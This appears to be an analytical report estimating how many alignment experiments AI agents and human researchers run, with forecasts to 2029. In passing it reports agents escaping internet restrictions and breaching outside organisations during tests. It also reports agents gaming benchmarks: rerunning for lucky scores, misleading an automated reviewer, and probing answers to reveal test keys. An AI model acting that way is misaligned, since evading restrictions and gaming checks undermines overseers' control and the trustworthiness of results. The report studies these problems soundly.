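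The July pause has ended, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. But a second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This could have been a bigger obstacle to automated research, because agents can't run experiments without tools, though agents based on older models could have continued.

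OpenAI promised to resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. By November 17, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real work tasks, so OpenAI had evidently let outsiders use a new top model. That suggests the September pause had at least partly ended. But the model may have been largely finished before the pause began, so this doesn't show that OpenAI had resumed all of its training.

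Anthropic's restrictions were narrower. After its models breached outside organizations during tests, the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post. It still had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, so these measures did not stop automated research in general. But the pause could have delayed alignment experiments that needed those environments, such as tests of whether a model stays within its permitted limits when it has access to real tools.

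## How many experiments human alignment researchers run

A five-agent team that never ran out of problems could try about 30,000 method variants a year on small models. Nobody seems to have counted how many variants human alignment researchers try, so an estimate has to rely on indirect evidence: the human arms of the two Anthropic studies, counts of researchers and papers, and the job logs of shared computing clusters.

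### Two authors and four published methods

The human score of 0.23 in the weak-to-strong study came from two authors who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest method trained the large model on all of the small model's labels. Another used only the labels the small model was confident about, and a third started from the answers the large model gave before any training. The last used reinforcement learning to teach the large model to write critiques that help the small model judge.

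The agents reached 0.97, but the comparison was uneven. The two authors worked for 112 hours, assuming eight hours a day, while the agents worked for 800. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the authors tuned existing ones. At $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the authors' time would have cost about $16,800 before computing, compared with $18,000 for the agents with computing included (own arithmetic).

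Wen and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried. Four methods in 14 person-days works out to about 64 methods a year for one person working 225 days (own arithmetic). The true rate was almost certainly higher, because tuning a method means trying many settings, and when an agent does the tuning, each scored setting counts as a method variant.

### Thirty ideas without a second try

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers through Surge AI, a company that supplies human experts and data to AI developers. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures.

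Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in a web form, including its objective, data sources and how to generate the data. A second expert reviewed every submission and could send it back or reject it. Chen and colleagues then wrote the code themselves and trained the target model three times per idea with different random seeds, for a total of 90 training runs (own arithmetic).

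The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't improve on a first attempt. This matters a great deal because the study gives a method zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could see which one and try again an hour later. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The best human idea on deception came with settings its author called "starting values to tune", but the author never got to tune them.

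The agents also had many more attempts than the humans. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. At 0.7 methods per agent-hour, a team of five would have tried about 22 methods by then, while humans had about four ideas per failure (own arithmetic).

More attempts give an advantage even when the ideas are equally good. Suppose human and agent ideas have the same average quality and their scores follow a bell curve. The best of 4 would score about 1.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6 (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They say their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea.

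The study is more useful as evidence about cost and speed. Eight hours at $150 an hour comes to $1,200 per idea, which would pay for roughly 80 to 140 agent methods at their full cost of $8.80 to $14.80 each. At one idea per working day, a person would produce 225 a year (own arithmetic). That pace assumes somebody else writes the code and runs the training, as Chen and colleagues did in this study.

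### How many people and papers there are

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, judging by the staff pages and published work of some 70 organisations. The number has grown by about 21% a year, which would put it near 730 in 2026. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out most university researchers. It also relies on guesses about how many people at the large AI companies work on safety.

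Those companies' safety teams are small compared with the rest of their staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column. The summary also points out that the count comes without a definition of safety work, so some of the 373 may do no alignment research.

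AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Assuming each fellow does three months of full-time research, they would add the equivalent of about 500 to 625 researchers working full-time for the year (our calculation). Some fellows work on policy and run no experiments.

Counts of published papers suggest a much bigger field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 370 safety papers in 2024, 744 in 2025, and 999 so far in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. If that conference accepts as many safety papers as the other two did on average, the 2026 total will be about 1,500 (own arithmetic).

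Most of these papers come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with readable full text, 150 (about 16%) were linked to an organisation or funder on the post's list. If the 730 researchers produced that 16%, and everyone else wrote papers at the same rate, the whole field would amount to about 4,600 full-time researchers (own arithmetic). That is probably too high, because dedicated safety organisations publish much of their work as blog posts and preprints, which are not included in the conference count.

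A broader definition gives many more papers. *AI safety*, a tally by the Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one US author, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, or 9,400 a year (own arithmetic). Few people would call all of these alignment research, so the figure works best as an upper bound.

Many safety papers don't involve training a model. Interpretability is the largest category in the LessWrong post, with 657 of 2,328 papers, and much of that work examines a model without changing it. "Alignment training" accounts for 457 papers, or 20%. Adding adversarial robustness, safeguards and scalable oversight (ways to supervise models on work that people struggle to check) raises the share to 48%. So roughly a fifth to a half of the field does work that might produce method variants.

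There is little direct evidence on how many experiments a paper takes. The closest figure comes from TasteVal, where the best human experts proposed about 49 experiments per task. A full paper could take many more, or far fewer if each experiment is large.

### What cluster logs add

Logs from research clusters are the best available evidence of how many experiments researchers run, because they record every job users submit. The three logs below predate 2025 and cover machine learning in general.

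| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Jobs | Jobs per GPU per year (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, two research clusters | 11 months, 2023 to 2024 | 24,000 | 4 million | 180 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, two clusters | 6 months, 2023 | 4,704 | 684,000 GPU jobs | 290 |
| Alibaba, one production cluster | 2 months, 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | 1,100 |

The Meta figures come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). The other two rows draw on *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), which describes the Shanghai clusters and compares them with older ones.

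The number of jobs is only a rough guide to the number of experiments. On the larger Meta cluster, 60% of jobs finished normally and 24% failed because the program returned an error. More than 40% of training jobs used a single GPU, for development or for evaluating a model. Restarts also distort the count. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times.

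In Shanghai, about 40% of jobs failed, and the median job lasted two minutes. On one of the two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs but used only 0.8% of the GPU time. The number of jobs is uncertain because *AcmeTrace*, the public release of these logs, contains 470,497 GPU jobs, about 31% fewer than the paper reports.

Only the Alibaba cluster has a published number of users, just over 1,300, so it is the only one for which jobs per person can be calculated. Its users averaged about 970 jobs each in two months, a rate of 5,800 a year. The cluster also served finished models to customers, so many of its jobs had nothing to do with research.

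The failure and evaluation rates from the other clusters give a rough estimate of training runs per user. If 60% of the 5,800 jobs finished, as at Meta, 3,480 remain. If only 7.1% of those trained a model, as on the Shanghai cluster dominated by evaluations, each user completed about 250 training runs a year. If half trained a model, which is an assumption, each user completed about 1,700 (own arithmetic). At three seeds per idea, the number Chen and colleagues used, those runs would cover 80 to 570 method variants a year.

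This estimate combines data from three clusters with different users and purposes, so it can't give a precise rate. The upper end of its range is probably too high for alignment research, because many alignment researchers have far less computing power than an engineer at Alibaba, and much of the work on a production cluster is routine retraining. Still, the range includes the 225 ideas a year from the human arm of Chen and colleagues' study.

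### A yearly total for the field

The table multiplies the number of researchers by the share who train models and by the number of variants each one tries.

| Human researchers, 2026 (own arithmetic) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers | 730 | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| Share whose work trains models | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Variants per researcher per year | 64 | 225 | 570 |
| **Method variants per year** | **9,300** | **170,000** | **1.3 million** |
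| **Training runs per year, at three per variant** | **28,000** | **510,000** | **3.9 million** |

The middle case roughly doubles the count of 730 to allow for fellows, university researchers and unlisted company staff. It assumes one variant per working day, which is less demanding than it may seem for somebody who also has to write code and papers, because changing one setting counts as a variant and a researcher can start several runs at once.

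Conference submissions provide a separate check. These conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so 1,500 accepted papers suggest about 6,000 submissions. If half of them involve training and each of those took 49 variants, the total is about 147,000, close to the middle estimate. This method counts resubmitted papers more than once and omits work that was never submitted to a conference.

The same method gives about 15,000 variants for accepted papers on alignment training alone, and about 230,000 for half of the articles in ETO's broad yearly average. The high case of 1.3 million would need about 280 variants for each of those articles, which seems implausible. A total between 15,000 and 250,000 is easier to defend, although the figure of 49 experiments per paper is a guess based on a different kind of task (all calculations are our own).

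One five-agent team, at 30,000 variants a year, would run about three times as many as all human researchers in the low case. Matching the whole field's 170,000 variants in the middle case would take between five and six teams, or about 28 agents, and would cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.5 million (own arithmetic). Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents at work in August 2026. If these estimates are even roughly right, the number of variants stopped limiting this kind of research some time ago.

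The two totals cover different work, though. The agents' 30,000 variants all train small models for half an hour, while human researchers also study large models and run experiments that last days. The human total also leaves out at least half of the field's papers, including most work on interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

### Choosing the question and building the test

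Before the agents started, people chose the failures, decided how to measure them and checked that the measurements made sense. This was much of the work behind the agents' experiments, but it isn't included in the human total, which counts only method variants.

Building a good test for the weak-to-strong study took effort. For the coding questions, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect answers at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess from the difficulty alone. They also used solutions from several language models to avoid a bias towards one model's style. The agents still found a shortcut. They grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct answers. On the maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right.

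Neither shortcut needed the small model's supervision, which was the subject of the research. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to exploit. Testing thousands of variants on a flawed task would have taught them very little about weak-to-strong supervision. A few days spent finding the flaw could be worth more than a year of extra runs, but those days are not included in a count of experiments.

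Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people build or choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. A researcher might then run fewer experiments but contribute more. A drop in the number of experiments people run would therefore be poor evidence that they had become less important to the research.

### The end of a purely human baseline

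Participants in the human arm of Chen and colleagues' study could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, as long as the concept was their own.

In ordinary research, human and AI work are mixed much more. By August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for more hours than people worked, and AI was doing large parts of most research tasks at Anthropic. Alignment researchers at these companies have the same tools as their colleagues and probably don't use them much less.

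This makes it hard to tell which experiments to credit to people. Agents probably ran many of the experiments behind OpenAI's record rate per experimenter that month. If agents let every alignment researcher test three times as many variants, the middle estimate would rise from 170,000 to about 510,000 experiments a year (own arithmetic, using an invented multiplier). Most of the increase would be automated research, but a survey of researchers would count it as human research.

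The cluster logs are too old to be a good guide to how much researchers run in 2026, but people submitted those jobs before coding agents could run experiments on their own. Logs from 2020 to 2024 may therefore be more useful for comparing agents with unaided people than anything researchers could collect now.

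## How many of the counted experiments are distinct

A five-agent team that scored 30,000 method variants in a year would have tried fewer than 30,000 different ideas. Agents working on one failure tend to settle on one kind of training and then adjust its details, and some of their submissions repeat earlier ones. The human total probably also overstates the number of different ideas, since it counts every changed setting as a variant, but the agents' records are detailed enough to measure the overlap.

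### One kind of training per failure

Chen and colleagues sorted their 1,601 methods into five types by the main way each trained the target model. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used self-distillation, in which the model learns to match answers that a copy of itself gives under better conditions, for example without pressure from the user. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. They attribute this convergence to the published literature, where one approach tends to dominate the work on each failure. The agents on a team also read the same survey and leaderboard, which may have reinforced the convergence.

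Shannon entropy turns a set of shares like these into one number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the methods in each family, the entropy in bits is:

*H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)*

The entropy H is zero when every method belongs to the same family. The effective number of families is 2^H, the number of equally common families that would give the same entropy. If four families each contain a quarter of the methods, H is 2 bits and the effective number is 4.

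For sycophancy, suppose the remaining 2% of methods all belong to one other type. Then H = 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.14, and 2^0.14 is about 1.1. Splitting the 2% evenly among all four other types would raise the result only from 1.10 to 1.13.

| Failure | Main types of training | Effective number (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Preference optimisation 100% | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy | Self-distillation 98% | 1.1 |
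| Privacy violation | Supervised fine-tuning 96% | 1.2 |
| Power seeking | Preference optimisation 95% | 1.2 |
| Prompt injection | Supervised fine-tuning 94% | 1.3 |
| Deception | Supervised fine-tuning 90% | 1.4 |
| Hallucination | Supervised fine-tuning 88% | 1.4 |
| Jailbreaks | Supervised fine-tuning 59%, preference optimisation 38% | 2.2 |
| Social bias | Preference optimisation 61%, supervised fine-tuning 34% | 2.3 |
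| Concealing uncertainty | Supervised fine-tuning 51%, preference optimisation 45% | 2.3 |

Everything outside the listed types counts as one more type in the effective numbers. These numbers measure how the agents spread their effort, so a type they tried once and dropped adds little to them.

Even the higher values can overstate how broadly a team was searching at any one time. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning until about the middle of the search, then switched to preference optimisation when it scored better. A search that uses one type in its first half and another in its second has an effective number of 2 overall, but only 1 in each half.

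### The answer depends on the categories

Chen and colleagues also used a finer classification than the five types. For each failure, a Claude agent drew up seven to ten method families from the literature. The entropy across these families, measured over a sliding window of 41 methods, averaged about half its maximum, which corresponds to an effective number of roughly 2.6 to 3.2 families (own arithmetic).

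The two classifications can give very different results. Every method from the reward-hacking team used preference optimisation, so the coarser classification gives an effective number of 1.0. Under the finer one, the team was one of three that kept exploring different families until the end. Its methods presumably differed in how they built the training data or in what they added to the main objective.

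The number of distinct experiments in the ten searches depends heavily on the definition of "distinct". If any change to a method makes it distinct, at most 1,575 of the 1,601 methods count, because at least 26 were reruns of an unchanged model. If methods are distinct only when they belong to different families, the ten searches contain around 30, or 2% of the total, at about three families each (own arithmetic). That is probably a little low, because a search can move from one family to another over time. Counting only families is also too strict for most purposes, since two methods from the same family can work very differently.

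In the sycophancy search, for example, almost all methods used self-distillation, but 74% also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The agents typically used steering to make the teacher copy of the model less sycophantic. The restricted sycophancy search that closed 18.7% of the headroom allowed self-distillation but banned steering and several other techniques. On one of the three benchmarks, its winner closed 12.9%, while the unrestricted search's winner closed 33.3%. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a count of training types would treat both winners as the same idea.

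Similarly, the best human idea and the winning agent method on deception share a core mechanism. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The agent's version adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so the model has to learn to correct false statements rather than contradict everything the user adds. The agent's method scored higher, although only the agent could revise its idea.

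### Does a broader search find better methods?

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly a team explored and how well it did, though one would be expected if near-copies wasted computing time. Over an average search, the spread of ideas declined only slightly while the best score kept rising. The score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search, which Chen and colleagues describe as the exploratory phase. But the agents explored almost as broadly later on, so progress probably slowed more because easy improvements ran short than because the agents lost breadth.

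For jailbreaks, they also tried to broaden the search by giving some teams five different human ideas, one per agent, and other teams a single shared idea. The five ideas raised the starting entropy from 1.5 to 1.9 bits, or from 2.8 to 3.7 effective families out of a possible eight (the conversions here and below are my own arithmetic). The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families. Teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead of both groups, though the difference was within the margin of error.

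A stricter approach had mixed results. In two further searches, the software allowed training only with methods that a model rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. On the benchmarks, the winning method beat the ordinary search's winner on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In Petri audits, it was much safer than the ordinary winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

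Wen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from breadth. They had Claude sort their agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles (groups of models that pool their predictions), and used entropy to measure how evenly the ideas of all the agents working at a given moment were spread across these families. Agents without assigned directions quickly converged on a few families, especially self-training. Assigned directions prevented this, and the team that had them also finished with a higher score. But there was only one team of nine agents per condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

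Evidence from outside alignment also favours breadth. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on 13 long research and engineering tasks, such as packing shapes and scheduling jobs. On one task, eight runs of the same agent levelled off at scores between 68 and 100, and more computing time did not close the gaps. To see why, the researchers mapped the submissions by how similar a language model judged their approaches to be. Each run mostly stayed in one region, refining the approach it had found early.

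Their remedy is to start four copies of the agent at set points in the run, each with the same files but no conversation history. The best copy continues and the other three stop. With the same total budget, this method scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate, shorter runs. On the shape-packing task, three of the four fresh copies stayed close to the old approach. The fourth jumped about ten times further than any single run had moved in one step at that stage, and went on to a much better score.

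These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents already start every cycle in a fresh session. If their agents converge because they share a survey and a leaderboard, clearing the history again wouldn't help. The value of breadth probably also depends on the problem. Refining the standard approach makes sense when it is already close to the best available. But if approaches level off at very different levels of performance, as in the tasks of Cai and colleagues, a few fresh starts may be worth more than a thousand more variants of a poor approach.

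### Reruns and seed-picking

Some submissions are not distinct experiments under any definition. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating, 26 were reruns that agents submitted hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten of the flagged methods copied a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight the agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one of these categories. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became a reported winner.

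The 26 reruns make up 1.6% of the total, so at least that share of the work was repeated. The true share could be higher, because the model that read the agents' logs was used to detect cheating and may not have flagged an agent that honestly tried almost the same method twice.

Unlimited scoring in the weak-to-strong study made this kind of repetition easier. In the most extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Picking the best seed makes the result depend partly on luck, whereas training 16 seeds and pooling their predictions reduces the effect of luck.

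Other submissions were not new experiments, because they tested no training method. Some agents took the five test questions they were least sure about, changed one answer at a time, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. That takes between five and ten extra evaluation runs (own arithmetic).

A limit on submissions would reduce the count but might not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed these tricks only when it was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the tricks reappeared.

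### How much of the best score is luck

Every measured score is partly luck, because a test has a limited number of questions and training has random elements. Picking the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one. If N methods are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's expected error depends only on N:

| Number of methods | Expected error of the winner, in standard deviations (own arithmetic) |
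|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The size of the benchmarks, about 200 questions on average, gives a rough idea of this upward bias for Chen and colleagues' winners, each the best of roughly 150. If a model's true score is 80%, the standard deviation of its measured score is about 2.8 percentage points. If the untrained model scored 50%, that is 5.7% of the headroom, or about 3.3% when averaged over three benchmarks. The best of 150 equally good methods would then look better than it is by almost 9% of the headroom, and the best of 30,000 by about 13% (own arithmetic, on assumed scores).

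The true bias is probably smaller, partly because the errors aren't independent. All the methods for a failure face the same questions, and near-copies tend to get the same ones right. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected error of the winner shrinks to:

*√(1 − ρ) × the value in the table*

Error that all the methods share raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which method scores highest. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls from almost 9 points to about 6 (own arithmetic). Reruns add no new ideas, but they increase the bias because each one can have a new random error.

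The methods also differ in quality, and the larger the real differences, the less of the winner's lead is due to luck. The next table splits the winner's lead over the average method into a real part and a lucky part, assuming that quality also follows a bell curve and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Standard deviation of true quality among 150 methods | Real lead of the winner | Lead due to luck |
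|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 points | 2 points |
| 3 points | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 1 point | 0.8 points | 7.5 points |

Early in a search, when the agents are trying very different methods, most of the winner's lead is real. Once they have converged on small variations of one method, most of a new winner's lead may be luck. Running more experiments at that stage raises the reported score even if the methods have stopped improving. The figures behind these claims are this report's own arithmetic, based on invented standard deviations.

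The remedy is to test the winner on fresh data. Its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so the new score has no upward bias from the search. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark for this. They then chose the leading method that did best on that benchmark for the Petri audits and the tests on larger models, which introduces a much smaller bias. The best of three equally good methods has an expected error of 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for the best of 150 (own arithmetic). The small-model Petri scores are free of this bias because they were used only as a final test, whereas the searches on larger models used Petri scores as a guide.

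The fresh data should come from a different dataset. Wen and colleagues' test set already included questions that were harder than the training data or came from other sources, but on maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those questions too. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. A new dataset loses its value if a laboratory keeps using it to choose between methods. Using it to pick the best of ten finalists brings back an expected error of 1.5 standard deviations, rising to the full 2.5 with 100 finalists (own arithmetic).

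## Yearly forecasts for 2027 to 2029 and what limits them

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many alignment experiments AI agents will run in a year. The nearest forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) estimates when AI could take over all the coding at a leading AI company, and how quickly research would speed up after that. A later update also uses AI companies' revenue and the current effect of AI on their work to estimate how much computing full coding automation would need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites "tentative extrapolations" in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Converting any of these forecasts into a number of experiments would require many more assumptions, so all the yearly totals below are this report's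 own calculations.

### What a budget buys

The simplest forecast divides a yearly budget by the full cost of one experiment. The three costs in the table differ by up to a factor of 10,000, mostly because the models differ in size.

| Yearly budget | Small model, $10 each | Large open model, $1,000 each | Commercial-scale model, $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
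| $10 million | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| $100 million | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The $10 experiment is a method variant from Chen and colleagues' small-model searches, which cost roughly $9 to $15. The $1,000 experiment trains a model of 32 or 72 billion parameters and scores it with one full Petri audit. Agents and GPUs cost $166 to $249, and an audit of 548 conversations would add about $890, assuming 30 turns per conversation. With five turns per conversation, the total would be closer to $200 to $300.

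The experiment's $100,000 price is also an assumption, because no published alignment study gives a price for experiments of this size. That amount would pay for 30,000 GPU-hours at $3 each (1,000 GPUs for 30 hours) and leave $10,000 for agents and scoring.

A large company already has enough agents for all these totals. At 0.7 methods per agent-hour, a million small-model experiments would take about 165 agents working all year, and 10 million would take about 1,650. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work in August 2026. The 100,000 experiments on large open models would need only about 100 agents, although each would use eight GPUs.

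Finding enough problems would be much harder. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 166 methods per failure on average, so a million methods would be enough for about 6,000 searches. If each search needed its own failure, with three to five benchmarks for the agents and one hidden from them, people would have to supply 24,000 to 36,000 benchmarks.

Vetting the benchmarks would be manageable. Reading 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one, at a minute apiece, would occupy 11 to 17 people for a year. But they would need thousands of well-defined failures to work on, and Chen and colleagues studied ten. A laboratory could get more searches out of the same failures by reusing its benchmarks on other models, or by repeating a search whenever it trains a new one. It could also run each search for longer, but late experiments have tended to add little.

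### The AI Futures Project's "experiment throughput"

The AI Futures Model has a quantity called experiment throughput, which sounds like the number this section is trying to forecast. It is actually an index of how much research an AI company gets done with its labour and computing:

*X = (α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155*

- **X** is experiment throughput.
- **C** is experiment compute. The exponent of 0.65 means that ten times as much compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much (10^0.65).
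- **L** is coding labour, from people and AI agents together. The exponent of 0.5 means that ten times as many workers count as about 3.2 times as many, because people or agents working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another.
- **α** is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters relative to labour.
- **ρ** sets how easily one input can replace the other. At 1 they would be interchangeable. At exactly 0 the formula becomes a Cobb–Douglas function, which METR (2026) describes as the simplest economic model of production with more than one input. Below 0, each input needs the other, so adding only one of them eventually stops helping.

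The value of −0.155 makes labour and compute slight complements. The results below assume α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1.

| Change in inputs | Experiment throughput (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same compute | 1.7 times |
| Same labour, 10 times the compute | 2.0 times |
| 10 times both | 3.8 times |
| 1,000 times the labour, same compute | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited labour, same compute | 88 times |

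With a different α, multiplying both inputs by ten would still multiply the index by between 3.2 and 4.5, since those are the gains from each input on its own scale. A laboratory with ten times the agents and compute could run ten times as many experiments of the same size, so a rise from 30,000 to 300,000 variants would count as roughly a fourfold increase in research.

The index also leaves out the quality of the experiments. The model multiplies throughput by "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An agent with better taste gets more research out of the same number of runs, and may well run fewer.

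These exponents shouldn't be treated as measurements, because the AI Futures Project describes only some of the model's parameters as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. The ceiling on the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is especially uncertain, and the modellers' 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the current pace. The model also describes research on AI capabilities, and nobody has estimated separate exponents for alignment. Still, the diminishing returns in the model fit the evidence from automated searches, where agents learned far more from the first experiments than from later ones.

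### Could thousands of agents compress months into hours?

Wen and colleagues write that, in principle, thousands of automated alignment researchers working in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. This is easily true for the number of experiments. A person who tries 225 variants a year tries about 56 in three months, while 1,000 agents at the small-model rate would try 700 in an hour.

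It is less clear whether they could *discover* as much in hours, because some experiments depend on the results of others and have to run in sequence. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study needed 800 agent-hours. Divided among 1,000 agents, that is 48 minutes each, less than half the time one of the study's longer training runs took.

One way to estimate the delay is to extrapolate from SkyPilot's test of autoresearch, in which 16 GPUs made the search nine times faster. If the same scaling held from nine agents to 1,000, a five-day search would take about 3 hours. Under the AI Futures exponents, raising both agents and compute 111-fold would speed up research by 11 to 21 times, so the search would take about 6 to 11 hours (own arithmetic in both cases).

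All these estimates are in hours, as Wen and colleagues suggest, but they extrapolate both relationships far beyond the evidence and leave the agents very little time to learn from earlier runs. The 1,000 agents would have to match the nine agents' findings in 6 to 11 hours, enough for each to complete three to five two-hour training runs in a row. In the study, the average agent had 89 hours, enough for 44.

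A larger team would also be harder to coordinate. Even nine agents converged on a few ideas when they had no assigned directions. Spreading 1,000 agents evenly across Wen and colleagues' eleven families of ideas would still put about 90 in each. The agents would have to keep up with one another's results as well. During development, Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when each agent had a local copy of all the findings and could browse it freely. If 1,000 agents each finished a run every two hours, each copy would grow by 500 results an hour.

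Running the search faster would also cost more. At $22 per agent-hour, 1,000 agents working for 6 to 11 hours would cost roughly $130,000 to $240,000, compared with $18,000 for the original search (own arithmetic). An urgent problem could justify the expense. Over a year, though, a laboratory would learn more by giving the same agents a hundred different problems, if it had that many.

### How far labour can replace compute

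AI agents make research labour much more plentiful, but GPUs remain scarce. How much the extra labour helps depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer or smaller experiments.

Published models of AI progress treat experiment compute very differently. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the rate of progress in algorithms depends on experiment compute and on how hard new ideas are to find, with no separate role for research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "compute" to mean only the computing that runs automated researchers. The paper acknowledges that experiment compute might strongly complement research labour and so limit progress, but leaves this to future work.

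There is little direct evidence on how easily AI companies can replace staff with compute, or compute with staff. Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies changed their mix of the two as prices changed. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs can easily replace each other and below 1 when each needs the other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review this work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and call its findings inconclusive.

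When they measured compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily. When they measured how many near-frontier experiments the compute could support, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all. Both estimates use the same companies and differ mainly in whether they assume that experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

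Chan and colleagues also leave this question open. They note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it. The alignment evidence is mixed too. Methods that Chen and colleagues found by searching on small models still worked on somewhat larger ones, while Wen and colleagues' method made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

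In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought examined the case for a hard limit, which relies on estimates of ρ from other industries. The estimate for US manufacturing, about −0.4, would cap AI software progress at about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company had. The next table shows his ceilings for several values of ρ, along with the gain from more labour at the same compute. Its figures weight labour and compute equally and, unlike the AI Futures equation, include no penalty for working in parallel.

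| ρ | 10 times the labour (own arithmetic) | 1,000 times the labour (own arithmetic) | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No ceiling |

The value of ρ hardly matters for a tenfold increase in labour but matters a great deal for a thousandfold one, so the disagreement will become more important if the number of research agents keeps growing quickly.

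Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He distrusts the estimates from other industries partly because they typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and applying them to AI means extrapolating by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress about sixfold.

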